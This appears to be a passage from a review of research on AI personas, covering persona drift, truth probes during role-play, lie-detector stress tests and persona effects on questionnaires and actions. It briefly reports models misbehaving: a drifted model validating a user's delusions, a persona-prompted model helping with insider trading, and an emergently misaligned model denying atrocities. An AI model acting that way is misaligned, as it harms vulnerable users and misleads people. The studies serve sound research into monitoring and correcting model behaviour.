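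The researchers then gave the model the story without any questions and trained probes to predict the ratings from its activations. The typical error was about 0.9 points on the ten-point scale, so the model had the information needed for its ratings before anyone asked for them. The ratings also related the emotions to each other much as people do. Distances between emotions in the model's ratings correlated at 0.93 with distances based on how pleasant and how intense people find each emotion.

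Steering changed these estimates, but the directions that were best for reading them weren't always good for changing them. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it, but adding it at seven layers together worked. Adding the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts worked at a single layer. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and steering generally had more effect on emotions closer to the target.

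This is good evidence that a model can keep a running estimate of something a text never states. But a story's mood is easier to pick up from its words than its author's character, and the ratings apply to the whole story, not to anyone in it. Repeating the experiment with a narrator who gradually turns out to be dishonest would come closer to testing whether a model infers a persona.

### Drift in long conversations

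Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the character it started with. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama-2-70B talked to itself. A system prompt set the persona in that study, but the default assistant can drift too.

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. On average, the target models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen's replies were cautious at first, but a later one included "You're not losing touch with reality", even though the user had mentioned that their family was worried.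 When the researchers replayed the user's messages with activation capping, Qwen's replies stayed measured.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest user message, rather than on a character built up over many turns. The researchers converted each user message into a numerical summary of its meaning and tested how well the summary predicted the model's position in its next reply. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This would make sense if each message largely sets the position afresh, because the size of a move also depends on where the previous message had put the model.

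This is evidence against the idea that the model settles on a character and keeps it. Its position seems to depend more on the current request. Asking for a checklist moves it toward the assistant, while asking what it feels like to run out of tokens moves it away. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. Although the broker description was still in the prompt and Qwen had consistently given unethical help earlier, it eventually refused half the time when asked to help obtain a fake passport.

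A Bayesian account can explain some of this, because each helpful explanation is new evidence for the assistant persona, but it would have to weight recent messages much more heavily than earlier ones. A stable character could also sound different when comforting someone than when fixing code, so a change of position on one axis doesn't necessarily mean the character has changed. The latest message also isn't independent of earlier ones, since emotional messages tend to follow one another.

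In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation history by asking the same question after different conversations. They used 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents. They copied a session at various points, asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard assistant.

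After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. A typical change was from denying any preferences to choosing Python. The earlier conversation therefore affects the response even when the latest message is the same. But the effect was usually present at the first point measured and did not grow over the session, and shuffled or unrelated sessions had comparable effects. The models seem to respond to having a real working conversation in the prompt, rather than develop a character from a particular shared history. They still identified as AI assistants, and the changes were mainly in their tone and willingness to express preferences.

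The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and some judges found an increase. Differences between models were more consistent. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing. Ding and colleagues measured the drift only in behaviour, and steering a model along one internal axis did not reproduce it.

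A short exchange, including a reminder that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences, could restore the usual tone. But the reminder itself shows the model how to answer the questions, and it also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, so this doesn't prove that the reminder brought back an earlier persona.

A model can also take on some of the user's manner. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports that in 2,940 simulated conversations, Gemma-2-27B's activations shifted towards the user's personality traits, such as being ironic or diplomatic, although no one had told the model to do this.

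### Which persona wrote this?

If a persona is an internal state, it should also affect how a model reads. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each as 22 different personas. The model then read the summaries as each persona and as the default assistant, and judged whether it had written them.

For each set of summaries, the persona that wrote them gave the highest probability of having done so, 78% on average. But the judgements weren't symmetrical. The pirate gave a 97% probability to having written the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only 30% to having written the pirate's. The assistant's probabilities ranged from 89% for the librarian's summaries to 5% for the pirate's, and tended to be lower for personas whose activations were further from its own (correlation −0.88).

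A simple explanation would be that each persona claims whatever text it finds easy to predict. G. measured this using entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads. Low entropy did predict the claims of personas similar to the assistant, but not those of distinctive ones like the pirate. A better predictor for them was

H(assistant) − H(persona),

where H is the average entropy on the same summary. The pirate tended to claim text that it found more predictable than the assistant did. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the assistant was among the three best choices.

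One interpretation is that the model makes a Bayesian comparison between "I wrote this as a pirate" and "the assistant wrote this", with the assistant always as the alternative. G. calls this speculative, and the evidence for it is correlational. The formula was also only moderately successful on personas held out from the analysis. When G. used the assistant's distance from each persona to choose between the two predictors, the predicted and actual claims correlated at 0.47.

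G. also measured the assistant's surprisal on text written by other characters, such as a pirate captain. It was two to three times the matching character's over the first 20 tokens, and then the gap narrowed. The gap may have narrowed because the assistant inferred who was speaking, or because it picked up the style. A model that has just read "Arr" and "ye" can predict more words like them without representing a pirate.

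### What the methods may miss

G.'s steering experiments show that a probe can be misleading on its own. Steering along a direction associated with entropy moved the model's probability of claiming a summary as its own from about 5% to about 99%, regardless of who had written it. Yet no single probe's readings had a correlation above about 0.6 with the model's answers. Steering worked well on the text before the summary, but steering in either direction on the summary alone made the model less likely to claim its own work. Someone who looked only for a strong correlation on the summary could have missed the effect.

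A direction found in one setting may not mean the same thing in another. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona it is playing. A probe trained on the default assistant may therefore become less reliable when the model plays another persona, which is when the probe would be most useful. The direction for the assistant persona also varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared persona vectors for the assistant with the English one, using a measure on which identical directions score 1. The average similarity was 0.92 in languages with plenty of training data and 0.71 in those with little.

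The features that researchers can interpret may also be an unrepresentative sample. Marks and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. Features learned from human writing, such as sarcasm or villainy, are easy to recognise. Features that the model developed from scratch in post-training may have no familiar name, so researchers could overlook them even if they strongly affect the model's replies. The autoencoder in the GPT-4o experiments is particularly likely to miss features added in post-training, because it learned its dictionary from text used to train the base model.

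## Whether role-playing changes what the model treats as true

A model playing Charles Darwin may write that light crosses empty space through the luminiferous aether, a substance that people in Darwin's day commonly believed in but that does not exist. The model may only be portraying this belief while still representing the claim as false, or it may have adopted the belief and now treat the claim as true. The reply could be identical in both cases. Any difference should show up in the model's activations, or in how it uses the claim once the role no longer calls for it.

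### What the role-play account predicts

Shanahan and colleagues argue that everything a chatbot writes is role-play, including the replies of the helpful assistant. They distinguish the simulator (the base model plus the procedure that draws tokens from it) from the simulacra, the characters it produces. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs if the model convincingly plays a character who has them. They say the simulator has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions", and that there is no authentic voice behind the characters.

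Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it names France as the current champions. On the role-play account, the model is playing a helpful, truthful person who would have believed this in 2018, and doesn't literally believe it itself. Shanahan and colleagues suggest behavioural tests to tell such errors from other falsehoods. If the model is making things up, its answer will vary widely when the reply is regenerated. If it is playing an honest but misinformed character, the answer will stay much the same. A model playing a deceiver may also give consistent answers to any one listener, but it has to tell different lies to people who know different things.

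The account predicts much less about activations, because it leaves open how the network represents its characters. The comparison with an actor doesn't establish that a model playing Darwin keeps a separate set of beliefs, because an actor has beliefs of their own and, on this account, the simulator has none. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote about base models, and they accept that fine-tuning may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

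### Falsehoods that Darwin would have believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B for signs that the models had adopted the beliefs of the characters they played. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had another model write 120 statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All these statements are false today, so a general change in how the model treats falsehoods should affect both sets equally.

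A truth probe, trained on the model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, measured the change in what the model treats as true. The probe scores a new statement higher the more closely the model's activations for it resemble those for true statements.

The researchers induced each persona in four ways. Two used only a prompt, either a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge, or a set of up to 32 biographical facts, as in the Hitler experiment. The other two fine-tuned the model, either on 300 answers written in character or through Open Character Training. This longer procedure trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on descriptions of itself in character.

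With the system prompt, Llama identified as the character in 100% of its answers about its name, birthplace and similar details. A judge model scored Llama's answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, at an average of 59 out of 100 for worldview, compared with about 5 for the ordinary assistant. This score measures how much the answers sounded like the character, not how much of the character's worldview the model had adopted. With 32 biographical facts, Llama identified as the character in 50% of answers and scored 30 for worldview.

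To see whether the persona affected the truth probe, the researchers calculated

gap = Δ(believed) − Δ(rejected),

where Δ is the average change in a statement's score when they added the persona. On Llama, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with the facts, and it was positive for all 15 characters. But this doesn't mean that Darwin's errors came to look true. Their scores stayed close to those of the other falsehoods. The gap arose because the persona lowered the scores of claims that the character would have believed by less than it lowered the others.

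The breakdown by type of statement shows this pattern, but it comes from a layer where the probe was less reliable. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the probe's scores by 0.91 for claims the character would have believed, 1.88 for the other falsehoods, and 2.38 for simple facts true in any era. Playing Darwin shouldn't make a model doubt simple facts, and the probe, which had learned from plain text, could not distinguish true statements from false ones in a chat format at this layer. The gaps of 0.86 and 0.46 come from layer 56, where the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time.

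The same problem affects an important control, which replaced facts about the right character with a random mixture of facts about the other characters. On Llama, the mixture produced a gap of 0.67 at layer 30, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right character. That would suggest that most of the effect came from reading about historical people in general. On Qwen, where the probe worked well in the chat format, the gap was 1.18 for facts about the right character and −0.27 for the mixture. This is some evidence that a prompted persona has a character-specific effect on the truth probe, but the effect is too small to make the character's errors look true.

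### What changes when the persona comes from training

For the fine-tuned models, Sturgeon and colleagues used a different scale:

z = (s − average false score) / (average true score − average false score),

where s is the statement's score. A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. They also tested behaviour. In one test, they made the model assert a claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

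The table compares three kinds of training on Llama. The last row is for a model that became emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

| Training | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary persona training changes what a model says but doesn't much change what it represents as true, whereas emergent misalignment changes both. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the truth scores rose by 0.17 after training on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's answers and by 0.44 after training on the same number of examples of bad medical advice.

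However, the rows concern different claims. The persona rows cover historical errors such as the aether, while the 0.28 figure covers denial of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The 56% and 82% also come from 390 statements in 13 categories, most of them unrelated to atrocities. The misaligned model often defended neutral falsehoods too, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, although their truth scores rose by only 0.01. The model's defence of a claim is therefore poor evidence that it represents the claim as true.

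Giving up a claim is also ambiguous. The real Darwin might have reconsidered on hearing that many experts disagreed, and the persona often backed down while staying in character. But 65% of the time, it defended claims that are true today and that the character would have accepted. It gave up the character's errors much more often, so modesty can't be the whole explanation.

The reasoning test has a different weakness, because the system prompt still told the model to be Darwin. A model that was only portraying Darwin convincingly should also use the aether to answer a follow-up question about starlight. The 35% rate may therefore reflect a shallow portrayal, and the higher rate after Open Character Training may reflect a better one. Asking the follow-up question after telling the model to drop the role would distinguish portrayal from belief, because only a model that had adopted the belief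 should keep using the aether.

### Whether a truth probe measures belief

Many properties other than truth can affect a probe's score. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing probes can distinguish truth from instruction-following. One prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe then scores a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". Nearly every existing probe tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. One trained on plain statements, much like Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, scored the correct answer higher in only 7% of comparisons.

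This could explain part of the gap for historical personas. A remark about the aether fits an instruction to be Darwin, so a probe that measures fit instead of truth would score it higher even if the model's estimate of its truth had not changed. Sturgeon and colleagues reduced this risk by placing the statements in the user's turn, so that they were not the model's response to the instruction. But von Klinski and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear whether the model would make those statements itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn.

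Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included system prompts with instructions to give wrong answers, so that following instructions no longer correlated with telling the truth. They then had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They inserted either the character's false answer or the ordinary assistant's correct one after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe ranked the correct answer higher in about 98% of comparisons. One existing lie detector did so in only 33%, although it had reached 90% when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

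The models' activations still distinguished true from false when the prompt called for a flat-earther. This is good evidence that the models were portraying a flat-earther, though it doesn't show that they used the distinction.

Longer conversations can produce a different result. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained their probe partly on prompts that called for wrong answers by telling the model it was "opposite day". They then gave Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a chatbot promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while answers about basic science kept roughly their original scores.

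In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories about similar subjects had much less effect when the prompt made clear that they were fiction. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. The back-and-forth scores fit that explanation, since a belief would not normally reverse with each speaker.

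Role-play is thus used to explain both truth scores that stay much the same, as with Darwin, and truth scores that reverse, as with chakras, so it doesn't predict either result. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model doesn't explain why their probe kept working. They used single questions, whereas the chatbot in the chakra conversation made related claims over several turns. Applying their probe to that conversation would show whether the model had lost the distinction between true and false or had only stopped representing it along the direction that Lampinen and colleagues measured.

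Prompts that assert a fact can also change truth scores. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used persuasive system prompts to convince Llama of false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F. A standard truth probe then tended to classify the false claims as true and the real facts as false, except when the claims were the most obviously false. The model also used the claims in related tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that it still knew they were false, but it could equally have accepted them provisionally, until they were challenged. A role-play prompt such as "You are Darwin" differs from these prompts because it offers no evidence that the aether exists.

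### Where a character's beliefs might be stored

A truth probe could miss a character's beliefs entirely if the model represents them separately from its own estimate of what is true. A reader of a detective story similarly keeps track of both who committed the murder and whom the detective suspects. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes on the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models could identify both what a story's protagonist believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe.

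*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a similar separation in models trained to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and incorrectly when "Bob" did. A probe trained to predict Alice's answers still predicted them in Bob's prompts, even though the model was giving Bob's answers. This resembles the arithmetic network of Joshi and colleagues, which seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before outputting one. But in both cases, the separation may have come from training that rewarded models for switching between two kinds of speaker.

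Sturgeon and colleagues used the historical material to test whether the model represents what a character would believe separately from what is true. They trained a second probe to distinguish claims the character would have believed from claims the character would have rejected. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, which fits the idea that the model represents the two separately. But the second probe may have learned to recognise kinds of statement instead. The instructions for generating the believed claims asked for superseded theories and old medical errors, while those for the rejected claims asked for invented historical events, among other things. A probe could often distinguish these without using any information about the character's beliefs.

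Steering would be a better test. If the second direction represents Darwin's opinions, strengthening it should make the model defend the aether more firmly in character without changing its answer out of character. Strengthening the truth direction for the same claim should affect its answers both in and out of character.

### Whether "believes" is the right word

Shanahan has argued elsewhere that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they came to track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict sequences.

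"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know (accuracy). It should treat rephrasings of a claim alike and treat the claim and its negation as opposites (coherence). It should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and it should help determine what the model writes (use). Accuracy alone isn't enough, since in earlier work by the same researchers, one type of probe fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not".

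By these standards, the direction that Lampinen and colleagues measured is a poor candidate for belief during the chakra conversation, because it reversed for one topic and not for others. Herrmann and Levinstein count such a reversal as a failure of uniformity. The historical experiment also gives limited evidence of use. After ordinary persona training, models were more likely to maintain claims with higher truth scores when challenged, but the average correlation was only 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for their probe scores and behavioural results, and don't claim that the models literally have beliefs.

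Other philosophers would judge belief by behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites Goldstein and Lederman's summary of interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, whatever a truth probe detects, a Darwin persona that mentions the aether but reasons from it only 35% of the time is a weak candidate for believing in it, and a better candidate if it reasons from it 70% of the time.

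*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief would attribute beliefs to language agents, which are programs that use a language model and keep their observations and goals in text files. The paper treats the sentences in those files as the agent's beliefs and desires. If that is right, an agent whose files contain the sentence "The aether carries light" could believe that claim even while its language model represents it as false.

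## Whether persona effects carry over to new questions, wordings and models

Most persona experiments use one set of questions, one prompt wording, a few models and one type of answer. Suppose a model answers questions about loans more cautiously when its prompt describes someone who dislikes risk. This effect might carry over in four ways. The same description might make the model more cautious on new questions, such as whether to take up motorcycling. A new wording, such as "Think of a person who avoids gambles", might work just as well. Other models might respond in the same way. The description might also change the model's actions, such as how many cards it turns over in a game of chance, as well as its questionnaire answers. An effect can carry over in one of these ways and not in the others.

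### Predicting an effect from an earlier measurement

Zhou and colleagues studied persona effects on new questions, with new wordings and in other models. They measured a persona effect as the change in an answer's log odds. For example, a model might agree to invest in a friend's restaurant with probability 0.73 when the prompt describes someone comfortable with risk, and 0.27 when it describes someone who isn't. The log odds are then about 1 and −1, so the persona effect is about 2.

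These effects were measured in base models and again after post-training. The gain is the number that multiplies the base-model effect to give the effect after post-training. With a gain of 1.5, an effect of 2 in the base model predicts an effect of 3 after training, for example if the two probabilities moved to 0.82 and 0.18.

Shared scaling is the simplest way to make such predictions. It uses one gain for everything:

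ŷ = g · x,

where x is the effect in the base model and ŷ is the predicted effect after training. If g is 1.5, training strengthens the effects of religion, sleep quality and tolerance for risk by the same proportion. The alternative is to estimate separate gains, one for each combination of attribute and type of question. When the model or the prompt changes, a researcher can reuse the old gains or estimate new ones from fresh data, which Zhou and colleagues call refitting.

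Separate gains always fit the questions used to estimate them at least as well as a shared gain does, so the fair comparison is on new questions. Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions with

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²,

where y is the effect they actually measured. (They also weighted the terms so that each category of attribute and type of question counted equally.) A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that no attribute has any effect scores 0. If the true effects are 3 and 1 and the predictions are 2.5 and 1.5, Q² is 0.95. Differences in Q² are given in points, each worth 0.01.

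The experiment covered 57 attributes, conveyed by short statements such as "You accept moderate risk." Each prompt contained one statement, a situation and a choice between answers A and B. The questions were about opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues estimated the gains from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They used seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

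### New questions

On the new questions, shared scaling alone reached a Q² between 0.62 and 0.79. Separate gains added 3.1 points in OLMo-3, 1.3 in Qwen2.5 and 2.1 in Tülu-3, but the Tülu-3 result was too uncertain to be significant after Zhou and colleagues corrected for testing seven pairs. The other four pairs showed no significant benefit. OLMo-3 was the only pair in which the benefit remained significant when the researchers used a chat format, reversed the order of the answers or replaced the test questions with an independently written set.

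Even in OLMo-3, the improvement was modest, reducing the typical error from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds, or by about 4%. But it shows that training did not simply strengthen every persona effect equally. The first stage of OLMo-3's post-training, which uses example responses, strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effects of gender on all three question types. The next stage, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, changed the effects by about as much overall, but multiplying every effect by the same number described this change far better than it described the first stage's change.

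This method needs the base model's effect on a new question to predict the effect after training. The experiment shows that a rule about training carries over to new questions, but not that someone could predict a risk-tolerant persona's answer without asking any model. The success of shared scaling is perhaps more informative about personas, because much of the pattern must already have been present before post-training. This supports the idea that assistants inherit their ways of portraying people from base models. However, a multiplier can't represent an effect that training creates where the base model had none, and such effects may account for some of the prediction error.

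### Other models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether gains carry over between models by estimating them in one pair of base and trained models and using them to predict the effects of training in another. They kept the second pair's own base-model effects and multiplied all the transferred gains by a single number, in case that pair responded more or less strongly overall. The transferred gains did worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42 possible transfers among seven pairs, and significantly worse in 29.

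The table shows how each model's score changed, in points, when separate gains replaced shared scaling. The last column averages over the six other pairs the model could borrow from.

| Model | Q² with shared scaling | Change with its own gains | Change with borrowed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.64 | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.79 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.62 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.77 | +1.3 | −3.5 |
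| Qwen3 | 0.73 | +0.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.78 | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.72 | +2.1 | −1.2 |

A more flexible version adjusted both the average gain and the weight given to the borrowed differences between attributes. It avoided significant losses, but only because it could give the borrowed differences no weight, leaving just shared scaling. Its median benefit was 0.03 points. Without the comparison with shared scaling, a researcher might have thought the borrowed gains produced an improvement that came from fitting the new model's own data.

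Noise in the estimates seems to explain only about 8% of the typical gap between borrowed and refitted gains in the 29 transfers with significant losses. Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1 come from the same base model, but neither one's gains improved predictions for the other, so the details of post-training seem to matter.

The persona effects themselves were still fairly similar across models. When Zhou and colleagues predicted one post-trained model's effects from another's using a single multiplier, the median Q² was 0.47. Tülu-3's effects predicted Llama-3.1's with a Q² of 0.70. A persona effect can therefore be broadly similar in two models even when training changed it differently in each. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent similar characters, because almost any reader would expect a risk-tolerant person to choose the riskier option.

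### New wordings

The original prompts addressed the model as "you" in a line beginning "Persona:" and asked which option it would choose. The new wording described "the respondent" in the third person and asked for that person's selection. Gains refitted to this wording predicted the effects of training better than the original gains in all six pairs tested, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The original gains did worse than shared scaling in OLMo-3, Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1 but remained useful in Qwen3.

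Other changes to the prompt often did less harm. When Zhou and colleagues kept the wording but replaced the four sample questions at the start of the prompt, the old gains still beat shared scaling in four of the six pairs. They also set prompts in the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia and India, using 16 psychological attributes. Gains from one country worked almost as well in the others as refitted gains. In OLMo-3, for example, the transferred gains added 2.55 points and the refitted gains added 2.65.

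Comparing the old and new gains directly would have hidden the problem with rewording. Their correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, but Zhou and colleagues calculated these without first subtracting the average gain, so the average counted as agreement. Suppose training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 2.2 and the effect of religion by 1.8 with one wording, and the reverse with another. Calculated the same way, the correlation between the two sets of gains is 0.98, even though training strengthens a different attribute more with each wording. If the base-model effects are all 1, using the old gains to predict the effects with the new wording gives errors of about 0.36 and 0.44, even after multiplying the old gains by the best-fitting factor. Using a gain of 2 for both attributes gives errors of only 0.2. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted the averages, the correlations in their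 data fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

Most of each persona effect carried over to the new wording. In five of six post-trained models, the original effects, without any adjustment, predicted the effects under the new wording with a Q² of 0.69 to 0.81. Qwen3's Q² was only 0.28, but scaling the predictions by a single multiplier raised it to 0.81, so the new wording had mainly changed how strongly the model responded. If a model infers much the same person from both prompts, most of the effects should carry over like this. The remaining differences matter most when researchers compare attributes, for example to find out whether religion affects an answer more than age does.

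Adding more information about the character made a much larger difference. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait into a full profile of a person, or changed one detail of the profile, the effect in base models was only 2% to 10% as large as the effect of the same attribute in a short prompt. A Bayesian account predicts some reduction, because a full profile already contains a lot of evidence about the person. But the profiles were also much longer, some with thousands of tokens, so the model may have given one sentence less weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

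Lutz and colleagues found that the format of a persona prompt can matter more than its exact phrasing. They combined three ways of assigning a role with three ways of indicating identity, all taken from earlier papers, and tested the nine combinations on 15 social groups and five models. They counted words in the models' self-descriptions that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male characters, such as "resilience" for Black women.

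Names and interviews produced the fewest of these words in every model. They also reduced the differences between groups in the number of these words. Rephrasing a prompt within the same format had no significant effect on those differences, which suggests that not just any change of wording would have reduced them.

Format also affected whether characters described as Hispanic switched to another language. OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language with prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", but none when the interview format gave the same ethnicity. The word "Hispanic" appeared in both prompts, so its association with Spanish can't be the only cause. The interview may have prevented the switch because it already contained the character's answers in English, which is evidence that the character writes in English. Llama-3.1-8B instead switched languages slightly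 more often after an interview than when the prompt addressed it directly.

A new wording may also lead a model to infer a different person. Lutz and colleagues chose certain surnames because they are common among Black Americans, but some of these led to French characters, such as a Mr. Jeanbaptiste who lived in Paris. If such a character answers differently from one described as "a Black man", the model hasn't necessarily been inconsistent.

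### What a choice between A and B leaves out

Zhou and colleagues tested small models on forced choices, and calculated the log odds from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" rather than from written answers. A model's written answer can differ from the option with the higher probability, especially if the model would normally reason first.

Log odds can also change considerably without changing the answer. If a persona lowers the log odds from 8 to 6, the effect is 2, as in the restaurant example, but the probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%. This can happen in practice, since Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases in the survey experiment by Lutz and colleagues.

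### From self-description to action

The Big Five tests showed that persona prompts easily change how models answer personality questionnaires. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether these prompts also change what models do. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, either an agreeable persona or one good at self-regulation, and compared the results with those for ordinary system prompts.

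The behavioural test for the agreeable persona measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after the user gave an opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether its answer changed. The test for the self-regulating persona was a card game in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards win points and bad cards lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.

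Han and colleagues measured how well each score predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. With a coefficient of 4, each standard deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds that the prompt contained the persona by about 55, compared with only 1.2 for a coefficient of 0.2. The ranges cover three ways of writing the persona prompt.

| Persona | Coefficient for self-description | Coefficient for behaviour |
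|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulating | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The persona was easy to identify from models' self-descriptions but hardly showed in their behaviour. Without these personas, models' self-descriptions also predicted their behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

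These results show that a trait doesn't automatically carry over from a questionnaire to a task, but the tests may have been too indirect to detect a real change. For example, an agreeable person can keep a moral judgement when someone disagrees. Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The analysis also pooled all 12 models, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

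Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same researchers, addressed the problem of broad traits in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is similar to the figure for people. Standard personality questions barely predicted behaviour.

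Much of the link disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models described themselves fairly consistently in both settings, but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. This suggests that when the questions and the task shared a conversation, the earlier answers in the prompt influenced the behaviour. For honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence held up when it reviewed its answers, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

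Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 character descriptions to see whether a persona would restore the link. The personas generally made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but none of the models that had lost the link regained it. The test measured only whether characters who described themselves as less sycophantic also behaved that way, so a persona could have changed a model's actions without bringing them closer to its self-description.

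Personas can change actions considerably when they describe the relevant behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, a model Han and colleagues had also tested, play a foraging game. It chose among nine numbered locations, where higher numbers meant larger rewards and a greater risk of capture by a predator. Each persona stated an attitude towards risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The average choice was 3.11 for the cautious persona, 4.45 for the neutral one, 7.18 for the bold one and 4.26 with no persona. The predator caught the bold persona in 58% of rounds and the cautious one in 15%.

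The researchers chose these three personas from eight because they were well separated, so the gap is larger than an arbitrary pair of descriptions would produce. A stated intention to avoid risk is also very close to an instruction. The experiment shows that a description can change actions, but the model didn't have to work out how a certain kind of person would act.

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) came closer to testing this by comparing instructions with traits. They simulated a hospital department whose members discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. One agent chaired the discussion and decided whether to operate immediately. The earlier reports on each patient were identical in every run, and only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed.

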